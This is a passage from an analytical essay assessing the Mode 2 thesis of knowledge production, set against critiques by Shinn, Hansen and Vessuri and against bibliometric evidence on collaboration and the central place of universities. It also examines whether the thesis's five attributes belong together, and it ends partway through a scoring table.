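Shinn proposes treating differentiation as something that people do repeatedly. He studied the makers of general-purpose instruments such as the ultracentrifuge, which separates particles by spinning them at high speed. These makers develop a device at some distance from customers' demands, adapt it for laboratories, factories and government users, and then withdraw again. An observer who saw only the adaptation phase would conclude that the boundary had gone. The example is also a problem for the Triple Helix, which Shinn accuses of the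 same mistake of treating boundaries as fixed properties that are either present or absent.

### Merged spheres and mixed organisations

Hansen (2009), in *Mode 2, Systems Differentiation and the Significance of Politico-Cultural Variety*, meets part of Shinn's demand with an account of the boundaries taken from Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann, a German sociologist, described modern society as a set of specialised kinds of communication, each organised around its own question. In science the question is whether a statement is true or false, in law whether an act is legal, in the economy whether somebody pays, and in politics who governs and who opposes.

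Organisations are different because they have members, make decisions and have to deal with several of these questions in turn. A research institute may exist to produce knowledge, but it also has to pay its staff, obey the law and keep the goodwill of its funders.

The 2001 book describes two kinds of blurring, one between state, market, culture and science, and another between universities, research councils, government laboratories and industrial research. Hansen argues that all of its examples are of the second kind, and that the second doesn't imply the first. When a professor founds a company, a university becomes entangled with a firm, but the firm's profits still don't count as evidence for a scientific claim. He also finds it paradoxical that Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons keep using the terms "science" and "politics" while claiming that the borders between them are dissolving. This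 objection is weaker, since people can describe a border as eroding and still name what is on either side.

Suppose a ministry appoints a university toxicologist to a panel on whether to restrict a pesticide, alongside a lawyer, an official and a farmers' representative. She reports that in the best available experiment, rats stayed healthy at doses of up to 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The panel divides this by a safety factor of 100 and recommends a limit for people of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. Members can bargain over the safety factor, because it reflects how cautious they want to be, and the farmers' representative may well argue for 50. But even a panel this mixed cannot settle the 10 milligram figure by bargaining or voting. Anyone who doubts it has to find a fault in the experiment or produce a better one.

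The panel may also act on evidence that would not meet a journal's standards. Two suggestive studies might be enough to justify a temporary ban on the pesticide, because waiting could hurt people. A toxicologist who supports the ban might also referee a paper based on those two studies and reject its conclusion that the pesticide causes liver disease in humans. Her judgments are consistent because deciding what to do and deciding what to believe require different standards of proof.

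Politics still affects her science in this example. The ministry decided which pesticide to investigate, and so which facts anyone would know. To decide how much abnormal tissue counts as damage, she must also weigh false alarms against missed harm, and people with different values could weigh them differently. But the ministry has its own reason to want her standards kept separate from politics. It appointed her because farmers and courts would believe her, and they would stop if they learned that she reported whatever number the minister preferred.

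Hansen similarly observes that opponents in public controversies over technology usually argue about which evidence is adequate and which scientists deserve trust, and seldom about whether science is relevant. Critics who accuse researchers of serving commercial interests are appealing to the separation between science and commerce that has supposedly disappeared.

The problem with this argument is that Luhmann's theory defines the different kinds of communication so that they cannot overlap. If a scientist accepted a result because a company had paid for it, a follower of Luhmann could reply that this was an economic act and not a scientific one, so no evidence could show that the spheres had merged. The claim that they are separate needs a test it could fail. Soviet biology after 1948 shows roughly what failure would look like, with politics taking over the standard of proof. Biologists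 could lose their posts for defending genetics, and the state's doctrine largely decided what they could publish about heredity. Nobody in this debate has shown that the fields described as Mode 2 work in a similar way, so Hansen's conclusion seems right, even though his theory would lead to it whatever the evidence.

Some evidence supports the other side. In 2002 the organisers of *GM Nation?*, a British public debate on genetically modified crops, held discussion groups to find out what people wanted to talk about. According to minutes that Hansen quotes, the participants thought about food, their families' health and what it would cost them, rather than sorting the issues into science, ethics and economics as officials did. But this does not show that they had ever separated the issues that way, or that the toxicologists who later assessed the crops stopped distinguishing whether a crop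 was harmful from whether it was unpopular.

### Does science have an epistemological core?

Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons give a more radical reply in the 2001 book. They argue that science has no fixed epistemological core, meaning a set of methods and standards that all sciences share and that must be kept clear of outside influence. They object that the debate still centers on maintaining a line between science and society. In a passage that Hansen quotes, they describe science as "a set of complex practices, deeply embroiled, integrated and implicated with society". If they are right, the critics have no core to protect from society.

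The premise has good support. *Mode 2 or the Emblematic Disestablishment of Science* (Vessuri, 2000) summarises the work of Peter Galison, a historian of physics, who found that theorists, experimenters and instrument builders form separate cultures within a single discipline. They coordinate their work through simplified shared languages, which he compares to traders' pidgins. He likens science to a rope or a stone wall, which is strong because its dissimilar pieces connect without matching exactly.

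But Galison was writing about physics, the model discipline of Mode 1. If Mode 1 physics had no single core either, the lack of one cannot distinguish Mode 2 from what came before. Vessuri similarly says that scholars of scientific practice had been developing such ideas for thirty years, and that Gibbons and colleagues' criticism of established science was not new.

Science can have a boundary without having a common method. Mathematicians prove theorems, astronomers observe stars and medical researchers run trials. It would be hard to write down a procedure that all three follow, but none of them treats a sponsor's wish for a result as a reason to accept it. The critics need only this much agreement about what to exclude. Hansen's version of the argument, taken from Weingart, even allows scientific criteria to change in response to outside events, provided the change comes about through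 scientific argument. In the late 1980s, for example, American AIDS activists pressed researchers to admit a wider range of patients to drug trials. They partly succeeded because they could argue that trials on a narrow group provided little information about the patients doctors actually treated. Outsiders helped change a standard of evidence, as the 2001 book would predict, but they did so by giving reasons that bore on whether the results were true.

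*Virtual diversity revisited*, a more recent paper in the dispute over separating science from politics, compares the two to the oil and water in an emulsion, which are hard to part but remain different substances. It adds that a distinction, such as that between rich and poor, can be useful without a sharp line. It defends what is distinctive about science as an institution, so many people employed as scientists may not be doing science in this sense. This protects the idea of science from scientists' misbehaviour, but it carries the same risk as Luhmann's definitions, because nothing could show that science had changed if every lapse counted as something other than science.

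The reply does answer a cruder objection, that research must become less reliable as it moves closer to its users. If the sciences have many standards, some of them may work very well in a factory or a hospital. That is a reason to judge each field on its record, which is hard to reconcile with either a general thesis about science or a general defence of it.

### The view from other countries

A change could also affect every field in one country and hardly any in another. Hansen writes that the proponents of Mode 2 seem to describe "everywhere and nowhere in particular", and that their work therefore reads like an implicit claim that all modern societies are converging, though he concedes that they never say so. But the European funding programmes, British research assessments and Swedish university budgets discussed in the debate come from a small and wealthy part of the world.

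Shinn criticises both Mode 2 and the Triple Helix for neglecting lasting national differences in the laws, career patterns and traditions within which universities, governments and markets operate. When Britain and France disagreed over where to build a new generation of particle accelerator, each country ended up with its own. Hansen proposes to study such differences through political culture, a concept that Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, had used to compare how countries govern biotechnology. Genetically modified crops show why this could matter. The prospect of economic benefits did not win public acceptance for them in Europe, and a government that expected society to "speak back" in the same way in every country would have been badly prepared.

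Vessuri, who headed the department of science studies at the Venezuelan Institute of Scientific Research, considers what the thesis means for Latin America and agrees that the 1994 book describes real changes. Developing countries had spent decades copying the universities and laboratories of rich countries, with very uneven success, and advisers were now urging them to join the new distributed networks. She doubts joining them will work any better. The international network consists largely of companies' internal communications, technical agreements and informal exchanges, and access depends on the connections and assets a country already has. Meanwhile, universities in rich countries were selling Latin America ready-made online courses, consultancy and research "solutions", and many institutions there were becoming their local branches.

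Vessuri's argument, which she makes without figures, shows that the word "spread" is ambiguous. A network can reach Caracas because researchers there help to choose its problems, or because somebody there buys its products. Only the first would mean that the production of knowledge had changed in Venezuela. Gibbons and colleagues partly anticipated her concern when they predicted that rich countries would take a disproportionate share of the economic benefits even as research became more widely dispersed. But their prediction is about who gains from Mode 2, and Vessuri is also asking who takes part in it.

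The thesis may still be useful outside the rich countries. Shinn says that Roland Waast, a researcher at a French development institute, found it fruitful for studying how the organisation of scientific work in Africa had changed since 1960. Even if African research did move towards Mode 2, the 1994 book's explanation, a surplus of graduates, would need separate evidence there.

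## What does the measured evidence show?

According to Shinn, the 1994 book offered almost no concrete evidence for the rich countries either. He complained that it asked few questions about how science had changed and gave many ready-made answers. He said readers could have expected data in later work, but neither the authors nor their colleagues produced any. He concluded that the thesis lacked the methods to drive a research programme.

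Shinn also claimed that systematic tests by others mostly contradicted the thesis or failed to confirm it, but this claim is less well supported. The five works he lists include Canadian publication counts, but also a comparison of the thesis with finalization, in which Weingart argues mainly from concepts and history. The list omits a 1996 British study that found partial support. Shinn conceded that researchers might have tested the thesis in unfavourable fields, and in a footnote he credited a group led by Joske Bunders in Amsterdam with promising work on biotechnology and health care that used hypotheses from the book. So the thesis did inspire some research, but his complaint that the book itself lacks data stands.

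Nowotny and colleagues answered in 2003 that both books were "reflective essays", not intended as empirical studies. They said the books aimed as much to invent a new language for research as to analyse trends in detail. This is a fair defence of the vocabulary, because an essayist can introduce a term like "context of application" without data, and readers can judge it by whether it helps them think.

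The reply explains why the books contain so few figures, but it does not protect the historical claim. A claim about the past has to be accurate even in an essay, and somebody still has to test this one before anyone relies on it. The authors sometimes presented the change as a conjecture, but they also called it irreversible and warned governments to adapt, which weakens the defence.

The thesis implies some trends that other researchers could measure. If it is right, different kinds of institutions should work together more, and more research should start with a practical use in mind. The 1994 book also predicted that universities would be "only a part, perhaps only a small part" of the sector that produces knowledge.

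### More collaboration

An early test was *Where is science going?* (1996), by Diana Hicks and Sylvan Katz of the Science Policy Research Unit, which Gibbons had directed. They used publication statistics to look for five trends in British research that either the 1994 book or a book by the physicist John Ziman had described. They found that researchers increasingly worked in networks, both within Britain and abroad, and that research might be becoming more interdisciplinary. The data were ambiguous about whether research was becoming more applied and resources more concentrated.

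A related report by Katz, Hicks, Margaret Sharp and Ben Martin used the Science Citation Index, a database of journal articles. According to Times Higher Education's *Collaboration sweeps research*, the report found that 40 per cent of British papers in 1991 had authors from more than one institution, up from 28 per cent in 1981. At that pace the share would reach about 51 per cent in 2000, and Hicks and Katz (1996), in *Science policy for a highly collaborative science system*, forecast that it would pass 50 per cent around then.

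These figures support the claim that research became more connected, but they provide less evidence about whether different kinds of organisation joined in. A paper by two physicists, one at Leeds and one at Oxford, counts as collaboration between institutions, and so does a paper by a physicist and a management consultant. For this reason, Katz and Hicks, in *A systemic view of British science* (1996), counted collaboration within each sector separately from collaboration between sectors. The figures also show no clear turning point. Hicks and Katz report that collaboration between countries had grown at a constant rate for over twenty years, so it did not speed up after the collapse of Communism, one of the two shocks in the 2001 book.

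In *The Production of Knowledge in Canada*, Godin, Doré and Larivière examined every article, review and note in the Science Citation Index between 1980 and 1998 that had a Canadian address. They assigned each one to every sector that appeared in its authors' addresses. The share of university papers with a co-author in another sector rose from 14.6 per cent in 1980 to 22.1 per cent in 1998.

About half of these joint papers were with hospitals. Most Canadian hospitals are affiliated with universities, so a paper by a medical professor who gives both addresses can look like a collaboration between sectors. But the share of university papers with a company co-author also rose, from 1.4 to 3.5 per cent, and the share with a federal government co-author rose from 2.9 to 5.3 per cent. The prediction of more collaboration across sectors was therefore correct for Canada, although papers with company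 co-authors remained a small share.

The change also varied by field. In 1998 mathematicians wrote 2.1 per cent of Canadian papers but only 0.3 per cent of the papers that universities shared with other sectors. Mathematicians did collaborate, as 52 per cent of Canadian mathematics papers had a foreign co-author. Clinical medicine produced 31.5 per cent of Canadian papers and 45.9 per cent of the university papers shared with other sectors. This fits Weingart's view that the change affected some fields much more than others, though medicine is not the kind of field he first had in mind.

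### Did universities lose their central place?

Godin and Gingras (2000), in *The Place of Universities in the System of Knowledge Production*, tested the prediction about universities directly. They found that research had spread to more kinds of sites, but universities remained at the centre, and the growth of hospitals, industry and government laboratories was closely tied to universities. Albert and Bernard, in *Faire utile ou faire savant?*, summarise the result as showing that the growth of research outside universities between 1980 and 1995 had not made universities less important in Canada.

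Godin and his co-authors extended the figures to 1998 and explained the logic of the test. The share of papers with a university author should fall if companies, hospitals and government laboratories did their new research alone, and stay level or rise if they did it with universities.

| Sector | Share of Canadian papers, 1980 | Share of Canadian papers, 1998 | Sector's papers written with a university, 1980 | Sector's papers written with a university, 1998 |
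|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 75.5% | 84.0% | – | – |
| Hospital | 12.6% | 14.4% | 51.4% | 67.1% |
| Federal government | 14.6% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 38.8% |
| Industry | 5.2% | 6.3% | 20.1% | 47.1% |
| Provincial government | 2.5% | 2.6% | 36.7% | 55.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a joint paper counts once for each sector. This way of counting favours universities when collaboration grows. If a hospital that used to publish alone now adds one professor to every paper, the university share rises, even if the hospital's doctors still do nearly all the work.

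But the counting method cannot explain the whole result. Subtracting the university papers from the total leaves 3,849 papers without a university author in 1980 and 3,964 in 1998, an increase of 3 per cent, while Canadian papers as a whole increased by 58 per cent. Company papers without a university co-author rose from about 650 to about 830, also more slowly than the total. For the 1994 prediction to be correct, the research that outsiders published independently of universities had to grow quickly, and it did not.

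Larivière, Macaluso and colleagues (2018) tested the same prediction worldwide in *Vanishing industries and the rising monopoly of universities in published research*. They took 28.4 million papers published from 1980 to 2014 from the Web of Science, a larger citation database, and sorted the authors' addresses into sectors by keywords such as "UNIV" and "CORP". They divided each paper equally among its addresses, so a paper with three university addresses, one company address and one government address counted as 0.6 of a university paper, 0.2 of a company paper and 0.2 of a government paper. Adding a university coauthor to a hospital paper therefore gives the university only part of the credit.

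Universities' share of the world's papers rose while the shares of all other sectors fell. In engineering and technology, the university share rose from under 60 per cent in the 1980s to 87 per cent in 2014, and industry's share fell from 25 to 3 per cent. Some of this could reflect universities growing faster than company laboratories, but American companies also published fewer papers, down from more than 15,500 a year in the early 1990s to fewer than 9,900 in 2014. Companies also increasingly published with universities, which contributed to 21 per cent of industry papers in 1980 and 76 per cent in 2014.

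This is close to the opposite of what the 1994 book predicted. The change is largest in engineering, where one would expect Mode 2 to be strongest. The prediction that universities would become a small part of the system has failed for published research.

One likely reason is money. Godin and colleagues cite studies suggesting that firms use universities to avoid paying for their own laboratories and to shift part of the cost to the state. The proponents of Mode 2 were right that firms would want more specialist knowledge and would look for it elsewhere, but they seem to have underestimated how often firms would find it at a university.

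### Did research become more applied?

The other four attributes of Mode 2 are supposed to follow from the context of application, so a rise in research that starts from a practical use would matter more to the thesis than a rise in joint papers. Hicks and Katz found the British data on this attribute ambiguous.

For Canada, Godin and colleagues used expert ratings of journals on a scale from 1 (very applied) to 4 (very fundamental). University papers written with Canadian partners in other sectors were more applied than the rest. But although the number of joint papers grew, university papers as a whole became only slightly more applied, with the average falling from 3.1 in 1980 to 3.0 in 1998. The papers written with those Canadian partners became more fundamental, with their average rising from 2.3 to 2.6.

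Proponents of Mode 2 could reject this measure, since they always denied that Mode 2 was another name for applied science. An engineer who worked on a hypersonic aircraft and published a new theory of turbulence in a physics journal would count as doing fundamental research. The objection is reasonable, but the proponents did not suggest a better scale, so it leaves the thesis without a test of its most important attribute.

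The same data show no sign that research with outside partners is worse, as some fear, at least by the disciplines' own standard. Godin and colleagues compared the journals in which papers appeared by how often other researchers cited them. Papers written with Canadian partners outside the university scored the same as other Canadian university papers. Papers written with companies scored almost the same, rising from 0.94 of the average in 1980 to 0.99 in 1998. The comparison cannot show whether the results were useful to the partners.

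Albert and Bernard asked what professors had to do to win the approval of their colleagues. They compared sociologists at two Montreal universities who received tenure between 1974 and 1983 with others who received or sought it between 1989 and 1998, after governments had begun to press for useful research. They interviewed the professors and studied their CVs. The later group had written more for other academics before tenure. At one university their work for outside audiences fell in relative terms, and at the other it grew, but more slowly than their academic work. The companion study found that economists put off work for outside users until later in their careers, after they had built a reputation among their peers.

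This comparison includes six sociologists in the first group and ten in the second, too few to establish a general trend. It also covers only the years before tenure, when professors have the strongest reasons to please their colleagues. Still, it shows how a discipline could become stricter about academic work while ministers asked for the opposite.

### Research outside the journals

All of these tests depend heavily on journal articles, and Nowotny and colleagues argue that articles are a poor place to look for Mode 2. They hold that its knowledge lies in the expertise of researchers and teams as much as in articles and patents, and possibly more. They suspect this is why critics overlooked its contribution to theory. A citation database may not include a confidential test report, a study for a ministry, software that engineers reuse on the next project, or the engineers' own skill.

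Larivière and colleagues found signs that industrial research is becoming less visible. They examined almost five million American patents granted between 1976 and 2014. The share owned by companies rose from 73.7 to 87.6 per cent, mainly because the share owned by individual inventors fell. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, produced five times as many papers as patents for most of the 1980s, but by 2014 the ratio had reversed. Apple never published more than ten papers in a year between 1998 and 2014, but registered 2,200 patents in 2014. Google published more papers than it filed patents until 2009, but in 2014 it had ten patents for every paper.

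Larivière and colleagues considered two explanations. Companies might be doing less basic research, as Bell Laboratories did when it closed its programme and shrank from 30,000 employees to 1,000 between 2001 and 2009. Or they might be doing as much as before but sharing it with fewer people. Larivière and colleagues favour the second explanation because OECD figures show American companies spending more on basic research in the decade before 2013. This is plausible, but their word "secrecy" does not describe the move to patents very well, since patent offices publish the inventions they protect. Companies also file patents to strengthen their position in lawsuits, so a rise in patents does not necessarily mean they are doing more research.

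Spending figures are useful here because they include unpublished research. According to the OECD, companies' share of American research and development stayed roughly stable between 1981 and 2013, both as funders and as performers of research. The share of the country's basic research done in the government's own laboratories fell from 31 per cent in 1981 to 14 per cent in 2013, and the work moved mostly to universities. There may be a great deal of unpublished research, but these figures show little sign that it displaced universities in the United States. Think-tanks and consultancies could still have expanded without much effect on official research statistics.

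If most Mode 2 work is hidden knowledge that leaves no trace in articles or patents, its proponents also need another way to know that it has grown, and Nowotny and colleagues do not offer one. In the same article, they praise publication studies, including work by Hicks and Katz, for finding more papers with authors from several institutions and more "grey" literature (reports published outside journals and publishing houses). It would be inconsistent to accept these counts as evidence of more collaboration but dismiss them when they show that universities are central to it.

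A more serious problem is that an author's address identifies an employer, but not who chose the research problem or judged the answer. A professor who spends ten years on a ministry's programme, with farmers on the committee that reviews her work, still counts as a university author. Universities could therefore stay at the centre of research while adopting much of Mode 2. The counts refute the prediction about where research would take place, but they don't show whether research has become more reflexive or whether non-scientists have more say over its quality.

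Addresses on papers can mislead even about where research was done. Hospitals in Quebec contributed to more than 26 per cent of the province's papers in 1980 but 18 per cent in 1998. Godin and colleagues could not tell whether the hospitals were doing less research or researchers had changed how they signed their papers.

Pressure to publish also distorts the figures. Larivière and colleagues note that academics had growing reasons to publish, while companies had no similar incentive and sometimes had good reasons not to. Part of the rise in the university share may therefore reflect how universities assess their staff. In the Mode 2 thesis, the accountability of science is one of the trends behind Mode 2. But if audits make professors write more journal articles, more accountability makes research look more like Mode 1 in the statistics.

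### After Noors Slott

The proponents returned to the question of evidence late, in November 2009, when a small group of academics and government officials met at Noors Slott in Sweden to discuss both books. Gibbons, Limoges and Scott (2011), in *Revisiting Mode 2 at Noors Slott*, explain that the aim was less to measure the books' influence than to find out what the authors had overlooked and whether anything in the previous 25 years might change their conclusions. They identified five areas from the discussion for science policy researchers to study: bibliometrics, regime change, the role of laboratory spaces, open innovation (firms exchanging ideas with outsiders instead of relying on their own laboratories) and the politics of innovation.

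This partly answers Shinn's complaint that the thesis had no research programme, though it came fifteen years after the first book and still left the research to others. In 2008, Hessels and van Lente had already called for more empirical research on the trends. Larivière and colleagues later studied questions relevant to two of the five areas, bibliometrics and open innovation. Their findings on open innovation were discouraging, since they concluded that companies were not moving towards open science.

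Ben Martin, who co-wrote the British report on collaboration, took up the first area in the same journal issue. In *What can bibliometrics tell us about changes in the mode of knowledge production?* he called the existing evidence for Mode 2 "at best, rather ambiguous". He then examined the most cited publications in bibliometrics and found some evidence that the field had shifted towards Mode 2 over two decades. Bibliometrics is a favourable case, however, because governments and universities are among its main customers. A similar shift in algebra or ancient history would tell us more about science as a whole. Martin also suggested that bibliometrics had changed what it measures, as researchers adjusted how they publish and cite to raise their scores.

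More recent studies cover part of the gap after 2014. Carta, Moro and colleagues (2020), in *The current crisis of academia-led research*, compared thirty leading universities in Europe, thirty in the United States and thirty leading companies in an international ranking of research institutions. Between 2015 and 2019, all of the universities fell in the ranking while the companies rose. This could be the start of a reversal, though a university that publishes more every year can still fall if universities in China or India grow faster. Such growth is a weaker explanation for the companies' rise, but thirty leading firms may be unlike the rest of industry. Rankings also do not show either group's share of the world's research.

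Shokhand, Kaushik and Mukherjee (2026), in *The field factor*, used 11.1 million papers from 1,639 fields of science, technology, engineering and mathematics to examine whether papers were more original in fields where companies published more. They counted a paper as novel if it cited at least one new combination of journals, and also considered how many new combinations it made and how far apart the journals were in subject. Fields with more industry publishing had more novel papers, and these drew on a wider range of new combinations, but the most distant subjects they joined were closer together. University papers accounted for much of the pattern.

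This is some of the more interesting evidence for the thesis because it suggests that university research may differ in style in fields where industry is present, which a count of addresses would miss. But it is a correlation, and companies may prefer to publish in fields where researchers already combine ideas from many places. Shokhand and colleagues also note that industry publishing is most prominent in fields such as biotechnology and computer science, which again counts against treating science as a single whole. Although they published in 2026, their data cover only 2000 to 2014, so they cannot show whether industry publishing has since recovered relative to universities.

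## Do the five attributes belong together?

The coherence claim is that research with one of the five attributes of Mode 2 tends to have the other four. Counts of papers and patents can show that one attribute has become more common, but not whether it tends to occur with the others. This matters to anyone who runs a university or a research council. A government that wants more useful research can choose among the attributes if they are separate trends, but if they occur together, it must also accept weaker disciplines and a smaller role for peer review.

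### A definition or a cluster?

The statement that Mode 2 has five attributes could be a definition. People agree, for example, to call a race a triathlon if it includes swimming, cycling and running, and no survey of races could prove them wrong. But nobody can learn from this definition how many races are triathlons or whether strong swimmers tend to be strong cyclists.

The statement could also describe an empirical cluster, as the name of a syndrome does. Doctors name a syndrome when they notice that patients with some of the symptoms usually have the rest, far more often than chance would predict, and suspect a common cause. A survey of patients could prove them wrong.

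Projects with all five attributes can become much more common even if the attributes are independent. Suppose each attribute occurs in 30 per cent of research projects and none makes another more likely. Then two or three projects in 1,000 would have all five (0.3 to the fifth power is about 0.0024). If a survey found 100 in 1,000, the attributes would clearly cluster. Now suppose each attribute spreads to 50 per cent of projects, for five unrelated reasons. About 31 projects in 1,000 would have all five, roughly thirteen times as many, although the attributes are still independent. An observer who noticed this growth in Mode 2 projects would be wrong to conclude that a coherent new mode had emerged.

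Gibbons and colleagues make the empirical claim that the five attributes, when they appear together, give research "recognisable cognitive and organisational stability". But they also accept cases with fewer than five and set no minimum, so a proponent can require all five in one argument and accept fewer in another. If a critic finds a project that serves outside users but relies on ordinary peer review, the proponent can say that it is not really Mode 2, so it is no counterexample. When the proponent later wants to show that Mode 2 is spreading, the same project can count because it starts from a practical use. Either answer is reasonable alone, but a proponent who gives both makes the thesis compatible with any result.

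In the doctoral thesis *Modes of knowledge production* (Cranfield University, 2015), Klangboonkrong asks how many of the five attributes a project needs to qualify as Mode 2, and how much of each. If the rule were at least three, 16 of the 32 possible combinations would qualify, and two qualifying projects could have only one attribute in common.

The attributes also overlap in meaning. When farmers join the committee that plans and reviews a research programme, their presence counts towards the context of application, social accountability and new quality control. A researcher who scored the committee on all three attributes would find them clustered together because she had counted the same fact three times.

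Some researchers avoid these difficulties by labelling whole fields in advance. Klangboonkrong reports that Heimeriks, van den Besselaar and Frenken (2008), in a study of electronic communication among researchers, assigned high-energy physics, astrophysics, psychology and literature studies to Mode 1, and genetics, biotechnology, computer science and information science to Mode 2. This method can show that the two groups of fields differ, but it cannot test whether the five attributes belong together, because researchers assume that they do when they assign the labels.

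### The 2008 review and the rival diagnoses

Laurens Hessels and Harro van Lente, innovation researchers at Utrecht University, examined the question in *Re-thinking new knowledge production*. More than 1,000 articles had cited Mode 2 by then. According to Klangboonkrong, they found that about 80 per cent of these treated it as an accepted account of change, often in a passing remark in the introduction or conclusion. They found only 13 important responses published up to 2007, and only about half of those were empirical.

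A 2014 post on the Interdisciplinarity Seminar blog describes how they proceeded. They divided the five attributes into seven changes in science and checked which of these changes other theories also described. Then they weighed the objections of the thesis's critics. The published article compares Mode 2 with seven rivals:

- Finalization is the 1970s thesis about steering mature fields that Weingart compared with Mode 2.
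- Strategic research is John Irvine and Ben Martin's term for basic research that funders support because they expect it to help with practical problems later.
- Post-normal science, for which Weingart took environmental research as the model, is Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz's term. They argue that people outside science should help to judge such work when facts are uncertain and values are in dispute.
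- The innovation systems approach explains new products by the way firms, universities and public bodies interact, often within one country.
- Academic capitalism is Sheila Slaughter and Larry Leslie's name for the competition of universities and their staff for outside money.
- Post-academic science is John Ziman's account of research after its budgets stopped growing, with more teamwork, more management and more attention to what sponsors want.
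- The Triple Helix is Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff's model of university, industry and government.

Hessels and van Lente (2008) counted eight rival diagnoses in the working-paper version of *Re-thinking knowledge production*, so where one diagnosis ends and another begins is partly a matter of judgement.

Mode 2 was the broadest of these theories, and only one rival described a change that it left out. Hessels and van Lente concluded that two of the changes Mode 2 described had likely occurred: research agendas had turned towards relevance for innovation and policy, and scientists interacted more with industry, government and other parts of society.

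The blog post's author was not convinced by this method because it assumes that theorists are probably right when they agree. These two changes were also almost the only ones with any data behind them, so theorists may have paid more attention to what they could measure. The theories are not independent, either. Jiménez-Buedo and Ramos Vielba (2009), in *¿Más allá de la ciencia académica?*, compared Mode 2 with post-academic and post-normal science, and found that all three describe science becoming more open to society's demands. As *An Epoch-Making Change* points out, these theories also share a starting point, because each defines the new science by contrast with modern science as it had developed up to the later twentieth century. If that picture of modern science is wrong, all of the theories could be wrong.

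The comparison is more useful for testing the claim that the attributes belong together. Slaughter and Leslie could describe the pursuit of outside money without claiming that disciplines were weakening, and Funtowicz and Ravetz could argue for outside judges without saying much about where research takes place. Each trend makes sense without the rest, though they might still occur together in practice.

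The critics' objections concerned the accuracy of the individual attributes and the thesis's generality, history, coherence, lack of theory, political value and failure to address the future. Hessels and van Lente thought the most serious flaw was the assumption that the attributes go together. They saw that critics accepted some attributes far more readily than others, concluded that "there is no compelling reason why they should operate together", and advised studying each claim separately.

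The advice is good, but the inference is weaker than it looks. Scholars may disagree more about reflexivity than about collaboration because nobody knows how to measure reflexivity, whereas they can measure collaboration by counting authors' addresses on papers. Disagreement among reviewers is therefore not much evidence that the attributes occur separately in actual research. It does show that the proponents, who had the burden of proof, had not demonstrated that the attributes are connected.

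Hessels and van Lente (2010) were kinder in *The Mixed Blessing of Mode 2 Knowledge Production*. By then the 1994 book had almost 1,900 citations in scientific journals, and they credited it with helping scholars and policymakers understand profound changes in science. But they thought it had also created confusion by "conflating interrelated yet independent trends". The phrase is slightly contradictory, since interrelated trends are not fully independent, but presumably they meant that one trend can encourage another without necessarily causing it. They attributed most of the problems found in their review to limited empirical support or conceptual weaknesses. More data would help with the first, but would not settle conceptual questions such as how many attributes make a mode.

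### Useful research under ordinary peer review

The proponents give some reasons to expect the five attributes to occur together. Nowotny and colleagues argue that Mode 2 has no stable set of disciplines from which to draw reviewers, so scientific peers can no longer be identified reliably. This would connect transdisciplinarity to new forms of quality control. They also argue that the setting in which researchers solve a problem influences their choice of topic and research design, so researchers cannot treat the consequences as somebody else's responsibility. This would connect the context of application to reflexivity.

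Neither connection is very strong. A funding council with a proposal that combines chemistry and economics can ask a chemist and an economist to review it without also inviting a customer or a campaigner. As for reflexivity, Haber's wartime institute worked closely with its users but did not answer to anyone its gas would harm.

Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, granted in 2002 that the separate attributes were "clearly visible" but doubted that they added up to a new mode. Rip and Elzinga both objected that research aimed at applications often has no new form of quality control. The studies that Klangboonkrong reviews contain several examples. Potì and Reale (2007) found that funders were strengthening strategic priorities and peer review at the same time. Funders can easily do both, because a ministry can choose a practical theme and let scientists select the projects.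 Albert, Laberge and McGuire (2012) found that academic scientists valued peer-reviewed publications highly but placed little value on writing for practitioners. In a 2011 study of academic chemistry, Hessels and van Lente found that practical success helped a scientist's reputation more in some subfields than in others, depending partly on how powerful the users of the research were. So even within one discipline, pursuing useful results does not always change how scientists judge one another.

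The other attributes can also occur without transdisciplinarity. Lenhard, Lücking and Schwechheimer (2006) distinguish fields that bring scientists, industry and the state together early from fields that combine the work of specialists later. They argue that both can contribute to socially robust knowledge. If they are right, research can hold up outside the laboratory even when the specialists worked separately most of the time.

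MacLean, MacIntosh and Grant (2002), however, described management research with all five attributes, so the combination is possible. But Klangboonkrong considers such reports so rare as to be almost negligible.

Klangboonkrong's own study was about what happens to Mode 1 when people outside science demand Mode 2. It treats quality control, meaning whose approval researchers seek, as the goal of research and the other four attributes as the means. In Mode 1 the goal is to satisfy scientific peers, and in Mode 2 it is to satisfy users and the wider public. If the attributes formed stable modes, scientists who wanted to satisfy users and the public would also do research with the other four Mode 2 attributes.

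For the study, Klangboonkrong first interviewed academics in 2013 who had founded spinouts, companies that develop university research for the market. Klangboonkrong chose founders from universities with strong research records because commercial and academic demands were likely to meet there. Of 245 people invited, 18 from 12 universities agreed to take part, and half of them worked in biology or medicine. Klangboonkrong then analysed what 72 expert witnesses, most of them with academic or scientific backgrounds, had told the science and technology committees of the British parliament about research priorities and public funding.

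All 18 founders gave strong evidence that users outside science, such as patients, engineering firms or their regional economy, mattered to them. Thirteen gave equally strong evidence that their scientific peers mattered. The other five gave moderate evidence, but four of them were among the first seven people interviewed, before Klangboonkrong began to ask routinely about academic research. Many founders were reluctant to promise a practical result, answering, for example, that research could become a product "if it has the right flavour".

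The witnesses argued that nobody can reliably predict which research will benefit society, so funders cannot select projects by their future usefulness. They said that peer review is the only quality control funders can apply systematically in advance. They also said that useful results might come from almost any mixture of Mode 1 and Mode 2 methods, so scientists should be free to choose. In their argument, disciplinary research should continue because it maintains the stock of knowledge that everyone draws on, and Mode 1 research therefore serves Mode 2 goals.

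The study is good evidence about how scientists defend their work, but weaker evidence about how they do it. Klangboonkrong says that it concerns what scientists told outsiders, not their everyday practice. The witnesses also had an interest in the conclusion, since they were asking for public money and wanted to keep control over how to spend it. The small group of founders came from universities that were unusually good at Mode 1 research. And because the analysis combines four attributes under "means", it cannot show whether those four go together. The evidence supports Klangboonkrong's conclusion that means and ends do not have to operate together as a stable mode. But these cases are still compatible with a tendency for them to go together, and testing that would require a representative sample of projects scored on each attribute separately.

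### Scoring three kinds of research

To illustrate such a survey, the table scores a late-stage trial of a new drug, an experiment at a large particle accelerator, and a consultancy's advice to a company on reorganising its factories. Consultancies are among the newer research sites in the Mode 2 thesis, whereas particle physics is a standard example of Mode 1. The scores are judgements about typical cases.

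| Attribute | Drug trial | Particle physics | Management consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of application | Yes: the trial tests a treatment that doctors may prescribe | No: physicists mostly choose questions from physics | Yes: the client brings the problem |
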